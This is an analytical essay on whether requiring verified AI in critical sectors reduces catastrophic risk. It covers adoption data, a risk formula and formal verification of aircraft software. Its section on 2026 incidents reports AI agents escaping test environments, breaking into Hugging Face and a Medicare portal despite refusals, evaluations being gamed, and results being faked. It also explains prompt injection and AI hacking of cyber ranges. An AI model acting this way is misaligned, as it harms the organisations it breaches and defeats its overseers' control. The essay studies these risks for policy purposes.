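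AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, are also common. Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed them, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given any agent broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Firms use them for coding, internal work and messages to customers. Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. The trade body techUK describes a more ambitious use in *Agents of Change* (2026), which says that agents already detect fraud in live contact centres.

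The pattern looks similar abroad. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI to some degree, and 40% were at an advanced stage, compared with 20% of regulators. A regulator that asked banks for proofs would therefore generally know less about AI than the banks do.

Many banks also use AI that they don't control. Outside suppliers provide 39% of the systems in the British survey, and 53% of those that firms consider most important. The three largest suppliers of models over the internet account for 54% of the supplier relationships firms reported, and the three largest cloud companies account for 79%. 81% of firms rely on vendors' assurances and on contracts for their most important outside systems.

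In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group describe vendors who change their models at short notice and client firms that can see little of how those models work. Such changes make some kinds of proof nearly useless. Even if a bank managed to verify its supplier's model on Monday, the proof would not cover a replacement that the supplier introduced on Tuesday.

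A proof about the safeguards around the model, like the one for the reservoir, would still hold after the update. The same advisory group suggests that predefined circuit breakers may be appropriate for some high-risk uses. For example, a bank could let an agent initiate payments but have a simple, verified program block any payment that would take the day's total above £1 million. This would limit the bank's losses, though the agent could still send £900,000 to a fraudster.

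Some banks are already shifting their attention from the model to the controls around it. At Bank of England meetings in late 2025, firms said they used to validate a model by understanding how its inputs led to its outputs. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants thought this was no longer workable for the most complex models, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. This suits a gatekeeper better than a proof about the model itself, although the firms were not asking for proofs.

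### Laboratories and unapproved use

Official counts leave out much of the AI that might worry a regulator. For example, an AI that designs experiments isn't a medical device, so it doesn't appear on the FDA's list. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to laboratory robots to create Coscientist, which planned and carried out chemical reactions. This demonstration doesn't show how many laboratories now use such systems, or how many of those laboratories handle anything dangerous.

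In laboratories, too, it can be hard to tell whether an AI is advising or acting. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. If a customer asks a frontier system to design an experiment and forwards its instructions without reading them, the laboratory receives an order from a human and the customer thinks of the AI as an adviser, but no person has decided what the robots should do. A check on the equipment would make more sense, like the DNA synthesiser's block on making known pathogens, because every order has to go through the equipment, whoever wrote it.

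Unapproved use by staff is even harder to count, since a survey of firms can only include the systems that managers know about. If a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a public chatbot, which isn't an authorised device, the hospital may never find out. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, and some of them almost certainly work in hospitals, banks or control rooms. But the danger can't be estimated from that figure, because it doesn't show how many people use ChatGPT for high-stakes tasks such as working out drug doses.

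A ban on unverified AI could make unapproved use more common. If a hospital withdrew an approved assistant because nobody could supply a proof, some staff would probably turn to the chatbots on their phones, where the hospital could neither test the model nor see its advice. Employers can instead provide the tools themselves, as the Bank of England has done. Its chief technology officer says in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* that the Bank has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000. An employer that supplies the tools has a better chance of knowing what they do, but this doesn't guarantee that they are safe.

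### Are critical sectors slow to adopt machine learning?

Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that they are, and that they have good reason to be. In this report for the New Lines Institute, an American think tank, he defines safety-critical work as work in which a failure would harm people or the environment. A model used there should at least be accurate at its intended task and give the same output for the same input. He argues that today's most capable models do neither reliably enough, and that this limits how much they can contribute to the economy.

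Carchidi relies partly on a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which compares 95% reliability (one failure in 20 attempts) with 99.99999999% reliability (one in 10 billion). The National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close this gap through statistical learning alone.

He also describes tests in which AI models planned how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems, but only 23.63% of larger ones that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, an older planning program that follows explicit rules, solved them all. The tests date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the exact scores are of little use now. But a high score is only evidence about the problems in the test, and doesn't guarantee correct plans the way Fast Downward's design does. Carchidi wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment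 over five years in systems that combine neural networks with this kind of explicit reasoning.

Carchidi's claim about adoption follows the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that new technology spreads slowly where failure is dangerous. The claim looks wrong for machine learning as a whole. Radiologists can choose from more than a thousand authorised AI devices, and grid engineers were using AI long before ChatGPT. In some cases, machine learning even acts alone where it could kill someone. Carchidi mentions one example, Waymo's driverless cars. Some of them stopped in the streets of San Francisco in December 2025 when a power cut knocked out the traffic signals.

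The claim holds up much better for general-purpose models. These sectors have been quick to use AI for advice but slow to let it make decisions. Genie finds documents, the new radiology tools draft reports but can't yet be sold for that purpose, and hardly any banks give agents broad autonomy. Banks have adopted general-purpose models quickly, but mostly for work that isn't safety-critical in Carchidi's sense. About 31% of the deployments in the British survey are in operations and IT, where a mistake is more likely to delay a payment than to injure anyone.

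This distinction affects how well Carchidi's argument supports verified AI. He considers separating a machine learning model from the rest of a system so that its errors can't spread, but objects that much of the benefit is lost if the model's outputs no longer matter for the system's functioning. That is too pessimistic for a system with a good backup. In the reservoir example, the AI decides how much water to store, which could be worth a lot of money, but the gatekeeper prevents it from causing a flood. His objection is much stronger for the radiology drafts, where only another competent reading of the scan can catch a missed tumour.

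The effect of a ban on unverified AI would depend on whether it covered advice or only final decisions. A ban limited to AI that makes final decisions would change little today, since banks and grid operators mostly leave those decisions to people. If the ban also covered advice, hospitals would lose their radiology devices and banks would lose most of their AI, and in most cases no verified product could replace them.

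People could also get round the narrower ban without intending to. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings doubted that keeping a "human in the loop" would still work as agents spread. A grid operator who had accepted 199 of Genie's suggestions in a row and found nothing wrong with them would probably accept the next one without much thought. The AI would then have made the decision, even though it was officially still an adviser. A regulator could better judge who is deciding by inserting a few deliberately bad suggestions and counting how many the operator rejects.

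## How much catastrophic AI risk passes through high-stakes deployments?

Exclusive use can reduce only the risk from AI systems installed in critical sectors. These include a faulty grid controller, but not a chatbot that helps a terrorist grow a virus or an experimental model that escapes from its developer's computers. In an illustrative calculation, an exclusive-use rule removes 25% of all catastrophic AI risk if accidents are the main danger, but only 6.5% if misuse and loss of control are. Researchers disagree about which of these dangers is greater. Some evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

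### Four routes to catastrophe

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Over 100 experts contributed, including advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated. Their list includes fraud, manipulation and job losses, which can do a lot of harm without killing people on a mass scale. Four kinds of risk seem most able to become catastrophes, and exclusive use affects them very differently:

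| Route | Example | Does the harm need an AI officially installed in a critical sector? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A hospital's AI recommends lethal doses after an update | Yes |
| Misuse | An attacker uses a general-purpose model to find a flaw in a water company's software | No, with a few exceptions |
| Loss of control | An agent copies itself out of its developer's data centre | No, but official control of a grid would make it more dangerous |
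| Gradual loss of human influence | Managers and officials come to follow AI advice that nobody checks | Partly |

An accident here is harm an AI does in ordinary use, with no attacker involved and with people still able to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents make accidents more dangerous because an agent can act before anyone can intervene. They also judge that current techniques can't make failures rare enough for critical work. In one experiment they cite, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

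Most accidents are too small to count as catastrophes. If an AI recommends the wrong dose, one patient may die. To kill thousands, a mistake would have to spread through a physical system such as a grid, perhaps into other sectors that depend on it, or happen in many places at once. For example, if 1,000 hospitals used the same dosing assistant and an update made it confuse milligrams with micrograms, all of them could start overdosing patients on the same morning. Bengio and colleagues warn of such correlated failures among agents that share an underlying model, although there is little evidence of them so far in deployed systems. A proven cap on the dose from each infusion pump would limit the harm.

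Most misuse doesn't depend on AI deployed in the sector under attack. An attacker needs only a capable model and a target, which may use no AI at all. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their attacks. A rule about which AI a water company may install doesn't restrict the AI its attackers use. Nor would rules for critical sectors cover someone following a chatbot's instructions for making a biological weapon in a rented garage. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, though it is hard to tell how far a lack of materials and equipment would still hold novices back.

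Prompt injection attacks are an exception. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them. For example, a fraudster could hide a command in an invoice, and a bank's own agent could pay out money. This misuse passes through an installed AI, so exclusive use could reduce it through measures such as a gatekeeper like the one on the reservoir.

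Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it. The AI must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Exclusive use affects only part of the third condition, opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A ban on unverified AI in power stations keeps it away from one critical system, but an unverified agent with access to cloud computing might still copy itself to new machines.

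A regulator could try to close this gap by adding cloud computing to the list of niches, since Bengio and colleagues count it as critical infrastructure. But frontier systems run in the cloud, so banning unverified AI there would ban them almost entirely, and the strategy would no longer be limited to niches.

The most capable AI may also be dangerous before anyone outside its developer uses it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research. These systems could have unusually broad permissions and operate out of regulators' sight. Thieves could also steal a model before its release. Exclusive use, as people usually propose it, covers places like hospitals and power stations, so it wouldn't apply to a developer's laboratory.

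People could also lose control without any AI resisting them. If they relied on AI for enough decisions and important functions, they might gradually stop directing their own institutions. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. Some of this risk would pass through banks, hospitals and government offices, but proofs would do little to reduce it. A bank could prove that its lending system never exceeds a limit and still have nobody left who could judge a loan without it. Verified AI might speed up this loss of control, because people would have good reasons to trust it. Much of the reliance would also develop elsewhere, among students, journalists and voters who use ordinary chatbots.

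European law already makes a similar division. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as running critical infrastructure or selecting job applicants. It separately regulates general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A model can therefore be in this category before anyone has built a product with it. Exclusive use resembles a much stricter version of the rules for high-risk systems, and adds nothing to the rules for general-purpose models.

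### How much risk would exclusive use remove?

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see:

Risk removed = the sum, over all routes, of (share of total risk) × (part passing through covered deployments) × (effectiveness of verification there)

The share of total risk is the fraction of all catastrophic AI risk that comes from a route. The covered part is the fraction of that route's risk that requires an AI subject to the rule. Effectiveness is the fraction of the covered risk that verification prevents. If accidents made up a tenth of all risk, the rule covered half of that risk, and verification prevented half of the covered risk, then preventing those accidents would reduce total risk by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

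The figures in the next table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Effectiveness is 0.5 in both scenarios, which differ only in where the risk comes from.

| Route | Covered part | Share of risk, scenario A | Removed, A | Share of risk, scenario B | Removed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 0.8 | 10% | 4% | 60% | 24% |
| Misuse | 0 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Loss of control | 0.1 | 50% | 2.5% | 20% | 1% |
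| Total | | 100% | 6.5% | 100% | 25% |

Better verification can't close the gap between the scenarios. Even with perfect proofs (an effectiveness of 1), exclusive use would remove only 13% of the risk in scenario A, about half of what it would remove in scenario B with an effectiveness of 0.5. Whether the strategy is worthwhile therefore depends more on how much of the risk passes through high-stakes deployments than on how good the verifiers are.

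The covered part for accidents is also generous, because a ban limited to AI that makes final decisions would miss accidents that start with bad advice. Lowering the covered part from 0.8 to 0.2 would cut the total in scenario B from 25% to 7%, nearly as low as in scenario A. A broader ban would cover more accidents, but the formula doesn't count any patients who would die because their hospital lost its radiology tools.

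Small changes to the other rows matter less. If 5% of misuse happened through prompt injection and similar attacks on AI inside the niche, counting it would add only one percentage point in scenario A (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5) and half a point in scenario B. The example also leaves out gradual loss of human influence. If that made up a fifth of all risk, exclusive use did not reduce it, and the other routes kept their proportions, the totals would fall to 5.2% and 20%.

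Effectiveness can be negative if utilities automate more because of the proofs. If the rule increases the covered risk of accidents by a tenth, total risk in scenario B rises by 4.8%, which is more than the 1% that exclusive use removes by reducing loss-of-control risk.

The percentages can also mislead because they are fractions of the total risk, and people disagree about the total. Suppose someone who believes scenario B puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%. Exclusive use would then lower it by 0.25 percentage points. If someone who believes scenario A puts the chance at 20%, exclusive use would lower it by 1.3 points, about five times as much. So a person who worries mostly about loss of control could have more reason to want exclusive use than one who worries mostly about accidents. The person worried about loss of control might still oppose making it a priority, because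 93.5% of the risk would remain and the same political effort might achieve more elsewhere.

### Who thinks the risk is where?

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that risk arises mainly when people put AI to use. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work around it. They therefore focus less on what developers can do in a laboratory than on what hospitals, companies and governments do with AI.

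They have a separate argument for each route. They expect accidents to resemble those with earlier technologies, so the usual mixture of regulation and commercial pressure should work. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

On misuse, they argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, software security and checks on orders for biological materials.

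They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with disastrous results) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. They also doubt that organisations would hand consequential decisions to a system that hadn't first proved itself on smaller ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory.

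Narayanan and Kapoor's views resemble scenario B but support exclusive use less than it does, and they deliberately give no probabilities. If sector regulators already handle accidents fairly well, a requirement for proofs adds less. The harms they consider most important include inequality, concentration of power and loss of trust, which they think are serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. A proof about voltage would not reduce any of these harms. They include formal verification among the useful ways to control AI, but their overall strategy is resilience, which is closer to hardening.

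Researchers who worry about misuse and loss of control think the danger comes from what a general-purpose model can do, wherever it runs. Kierans and colleagues argue that the risks emerge during development as well as adoption, since a model could escape or fall into the wrong hands before it has any customers. Even some supporters of verified AI put much of the risk outside the covered deployments. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues worry about cyberattacks on infrastructure, which fall in the table row where exclusive use removes none of the risk.

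Bengio and colleagues don't take a side, perhaps partly because Kapoor was one of their contributors. Some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems couldn't cause loss of control. They relied on evidence from before December 2025, and by then models had disabled oversight only in simulations.

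Narayanan and Kapoor's reassuring argument about misalignment depends on two assumptions. The first is that good behaviour on minor tasks reliably predicts good behaviour on important ones. This now looks weaker, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave differently as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that AI also makes deception easier to detect. The second assumption, which the incidents of 2026 test fairly directly, is that an AI gets access to important systems only when people grant it.

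### Where were the agents in 2026?

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents came from an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well models could hack (OpenAI, 2026). They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The agents got out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. They also got into accounts on four other online services.

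The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether they had reached any customer data. Tampering with the public models could have done much more damage, because a great many organisations use them.

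OpenAI at first thought that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, later found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one.

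The Australian incident began in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards on public models. It retrieved public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the deputy prime minister described the impact as "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, reported no sign of a broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

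Anthropic has had similar problems. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that two of Anthropic's named models and an internal one had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Harmful code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Here too, the agents were taking tests, and none of the three organisations had deployed them.

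Exclusive use would have prevented none of this. The Medicare breach is the clearest case because health insurance is a high-stakes sector. If Australia had allowed only verified AI in its health system from the start of 2026, the agency that runs Medicare could have complied fully, and OpenAI's agent would still have broken into the portal from outside. Hardening the portal might have kept the agent out, but that is a separate measure from exclusive use.

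The incidents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view in some ways. The agents misbehaved while the stakes were still fairly low, and people responded. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype, and Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion. The Medicare portal was an outdated system, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such improvements to protect against both human attackers and misaligned AI.

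But nobody had granted the agent access to Medicare's non-public files. It got in even though the portal had refused its requests. This is a serious problem for the argument that AI must earn people's trust before it can reach anything important. The argument may still be right about AI that people choose to put in charge of a power grid, but it doesn't cover AI that breaks into one.

People were also slow to notice, and an early failure is useful as a warning only if somebody notices it. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, and its email went to a public inbox that nobody checked until the next day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason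 Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed under questioning at a parliamentary inquiry that the government might never have discovered the breach on its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.

The incidents don't prove the opposite view either. None was a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because people could still stop the agents without enormous cost. The Hugging Face agents were also taking a test that told them to look for ways to exploit software, so their attack is less surprising. The Medicare breach did less damage, but it is arguably better evidence of how agents tend to behave, because the task was only to find out about medical spending.

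Counting incidents can't establish the shares in the formula either. METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. These numbers are large partly because people searched for incidents. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on its review, while no hospital searches its AI's records on a similar scale, so accidents with installed AI could be common and mostly go unnoticed. The incidents do show that an AI can reach a critical sector from a developer's computers, which makes it more plausible that the covered part is low for loss of control.

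Counting frontier laboratories themselves as a high-stakes niche could raise that figure. If this increased the covered part for loss of control from 0.1 to 0.6 and effectiveness stayed at 0.5, exclusive use would remove 19% of the risk in scenario A instead of 6.5%. Developers couldn't prove that a frontier system is harmless, but they might be able to prove that the environment around it stays sealed, which is a much narrower claim about ordinary software. The proof would have to cover every connection to the outside, including those that engineers consider safe, even in a test environment like the one OpenAI had described as "highly isolated".

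## Can verified systems protect infrastructure from AI outside it?

Verified systems can protect infrastructure against some kinds of attack, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. They could reduce the risk from unrestrained frontier systems, which a rule about the AI inside a power station can't do. The best evidence comes from a military helicopter that kept flying normally in 2017 while malicious software attacked its computer from the inside. But a grid or a water company has far more equipment than a helicopter, and much of it is old. An attacker who can't break the verified part may also be able to steal a password instead.

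A proof can rule out a whole class of security weaknesses, while ordinary security work removes them one at a time. Suppose a program sets aside room for a 100-character message but never checks the length. An attacker who sends 500 characters can overwrite the neighbouring memory, sometimes with instructions that the computer then runs. An update can fix this mistake, but the program may contain a dozen others like it. A proof of memory safety shows that no message of any length can cause such an overwrite anywhere in the program, so even a more capable AI, which can find mistakes faster, would find none of this kind.

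### The helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this idea on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes how researchers developed their methods on a hobbyist's quadcopter. Engineers then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that has room for two pilots but can fly itself.

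According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a programming language designed to rule out memory errors. The researchers proved that the quadcopter was memory-safe and that it would drop any message that was malformed or unauthenticated. A drone that ignored every message would be secure but useless, so they also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter.

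In the second phase, they deliberately added unverified software, because designers can rarely replace everything in a real system. The quadcopter's main computer now ran a camera program on Linux, an ordinary operating system, next to the code that handled orders from the ground. The verified kernel seL4 kept the two apart. A kernel controls which memory and devices each program can use, and seL4 comes with a proof that programs can change only the data that the system's policy allows them to change. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter similarly.

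A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before the work began and at the end of each phase. They knew the design and had the source code.

| Test | Extra access for the red team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | None | They took over the quadcopter in flight, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere |
| Quadcopter, phase 1 | None; six weeks to attack by radio | They couldn't break in |
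| Both aircraft, phase 2 | Full administrator rights over the Linux part | They destroyed the quadcopter's camera program, but couldn't get out of the Linux part or disrupt either aircraft's flight |
| Helicopter, phase 3 | A disloyal maintenance worker and a camera with malware already on it | They couldn't make the helicopter leave its permitted area |

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes attacks on the 2017 flight in Arizona from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. Some subsystems failed, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls. (DARPA's account of an in-flight test mentions two pilots on board.) Hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the quadcopter in August 2021, according to Gernot (2021), one of seL4's developers.

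Much of the system remained unverified. The camera and Wi-Fi software was ordinary Linux code, which the researchers expected to have flaws. The helicopter's network software was written in C and had not been verified. An attacker who took it over could alter or inject messages, but the flight computer would still get only authorised commands, because the messages were encrypted. Most of the Ivory code had assurances against memory errors and crashes, but no proof that it would fly the aircraft correctly. The researchers proved a few small modules correct, including a geofence, which overrides all other software if the aircraft is about to leave a set area. They assumed that the hardware worked and that nobody could break the encryption, and they did not consider radio jamming. Their argument that all these parts together made the aircraft secure was informal.

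Such a proof holds only if its assumptions do, as Fisher and colleagues stress, so DARPA goes too far when it writes that the proof "implies someone cannot hack it". The red team's failure is valuable because the researchers could easily have overlooked an assumption, even though the proofs were logically valid. Six weeks of attacks by people with administrator rights was a good way to look for one, but a better attacker might still have found something.

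### From a helicopter to a pumping station

For infrastructure, the most useful result of HACMS may be that engineers can add this protection to an existing system. A water company could follow the same steps as Boeing. It would first move its old control software, unchanged, onto a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4, which adds no security on its own. It would then split the software among several virtual machines, with only narrow channels between them, so that an intruder in the billing connection couldn't reach the pumps. Next, it would rewrite the most critical parts in a safer language, and finally it would check what the whole system guarantees. Boeing's engineers did most of this work on the helicopter, although they weren't experts in formal verification. HACMS researchers also studied how to apply the methods to ships, whose control systems are more like a pumping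 station's than a quadcopter's are.

This approach works when keeping components apart is enough to make the system safe. A helicopter's camera never needs to move the rotor, so the two can be separated without losing any function. The approach is less useful if safety depends on many large programs all behaving well, or if the connections change while the system is running. A single substation therefore seems a good candidate, but a national grid doesn't, because devices constantly join and leave it and each one affects the others.

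Dalrymple's verified firewall would protect the links between such sites. In the November 2025 ARIA interview, he called the firewall his leading hypothesis for a first demonstration of the programme's tools, and he cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can be secure. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

The quadcopter suggests how a firewall like this could work. A small computer could sit at each end of the link between a control room and a pumping station. Each would accept a message only if it came from the other end and had exactly the right format, and a proof would show that nothing else could get through. A parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data, would check the format. Parsers are a good target for verification because, according to DARPA, roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in a standard public catalogue are related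 to parsing.

Nothing a stranger sent to the pumping station over the internet would then have any effect. But if an intruder has taken over the control room, the firewall will deliver their order to stop the pumps, because it will come from the right place in the right format.

The firewall was still a proposal in the spring of 2026. In her revised plan from that May, Ammann writes that the programme had fully funded its tools but still had money to allocate for applications. Her long list of possible applications includes cryptographic protocols, operating-system kernels and the running of water systems, but not a firewall. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, which leaves little time to build one, let alone persuade a water company to install it.

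### How good are AI attackers?

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a government body that tests frontier systems. It measures their hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where the models attack without human help. These are its main results from 2026:

| Simulated target | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, first tests | Neither completed it |
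| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos, by May | Completed in about 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos, by May | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | Failed every time |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | Completed in all 11 finished attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Completed in all 12 attempts |

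The May figures come from a second-hand account, Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, and the December counts come from Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

Cooling Tower is the closest of these to a power station. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that both models first failed there because they got stuck in the ordinary office computers in front of the control system. Those failures were less reassuring than they looked, since the control system itself hadn't stopped the models. Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, so the December result isn't direct evidence about pumps or turbines. But models that can get through a hardened office network will presumably reach the control systems behind such networks more often.

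The attacks are also cheap. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The five-hour figure in many headlines is probably for the fastest run. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. One of Windows' security features was also off, and a mistake in the range's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated company was small and, unusually, kept everything on its own premises. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and a bigger budget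 or a human helper might improve it. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks.

These results strengthen the case for hardening more than they test whether it works. Zero Energy relied on conventional defences, such as encrypted traffic and software that looks for suspicious behaviour on each computer. The models got past these by doing what AISI describes as original security research, so a defence that relies on attackers not having thought of something is now unreliable. A proof holds even against new ideas, at least for the weaknesses it covers. But the same models would be good at finding weaknesses the proof leaves out, and the helicopter test didn't measure this because its red team was human.

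### Approved lists for DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence of letters that the user types in. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers that provably make only approved sequences. Omohundro suggests that a biosafety board could decide which sequences to approve. An AI that designed a new virus could not get it made on such a machine.

Enforcing an approved list is much easier than proving that a sequence is harmless, because the machine only has to compare the requested sequence with the list, letter by letter, and start only if there is a match. Engineers could prove that a program does this correctly, much as they proved that the quadcopter drops unauthenticated messages. To prove that a sequence is harmless, they would have to model what it might do in a human body. With an approved list, the board still has to assess the biology beforehand, but it can leave out anything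 it is unsure about.

A machine that makes only approved sequences would also reject nearly everything useful. A stretch of only 100 letters has 4^100 possible sequences, or about 10^60, so no board could review more than a tiny fraction of them. A factory that makes the same medicine every day could work from an approved list. But a researcher who wants to try 5,000 new variants of an enzyme would need 5,000 approvals, and would probably buy a different machine. A list of banned sequences would hardly hinder research, but it would let through any dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to ban, perhaps including one that an AI had just invented.

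Dickson, the critic of formal verification from the first section, doubts that anyone will build a provably safe synthesiser. His main objection is that harm is difficult to predict, which is a good argument against a proof of harmlessness but doesn't apply to the approved list. His other objection applies to both. Even with a valid proof, a buyer can't be sure that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, because someone could have altered a chip or added a hidden way to bypass the check. He thinks the proof would need continual physical inspections, and he seems right, though inspections are more manageable than simulating a human body.

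Ammann has proposed a compromise that would allow new sequences. A computer would compare each protein that a virus could make with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This check is a conservative over-approximation, so it would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies. She concedes that it is too hard for current technology. It also covers only viral infection. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, and a poison can do harm without infecting anyone.

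Existing screening rules are far weaker than any of these proposals. They call for suppliers to compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The American framework of 2024 was a condition of federal research funding, so it didn't bind buyers who received none, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Neither calls for a proof that the screening software works. For now, making screening compulsory for every supplier would probably do more good than verifying the software of those who already screen, because someone with bad intentions can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

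### What attackers do instead

A proof covers only the attacks that its specification describes. For example, in WPA2, the protocol that protected most of the world's Wi-Fi networks, a phone joining a network exchanges messages with the router to agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make the phone install the same key twice. Each time, the phone restarted the counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. Two packets could then be encrypted the same way, which often let the attacker work out what they contained. The proof was still correct, because the attacker never learned the key, but it didn't cover when the phone should install the key.

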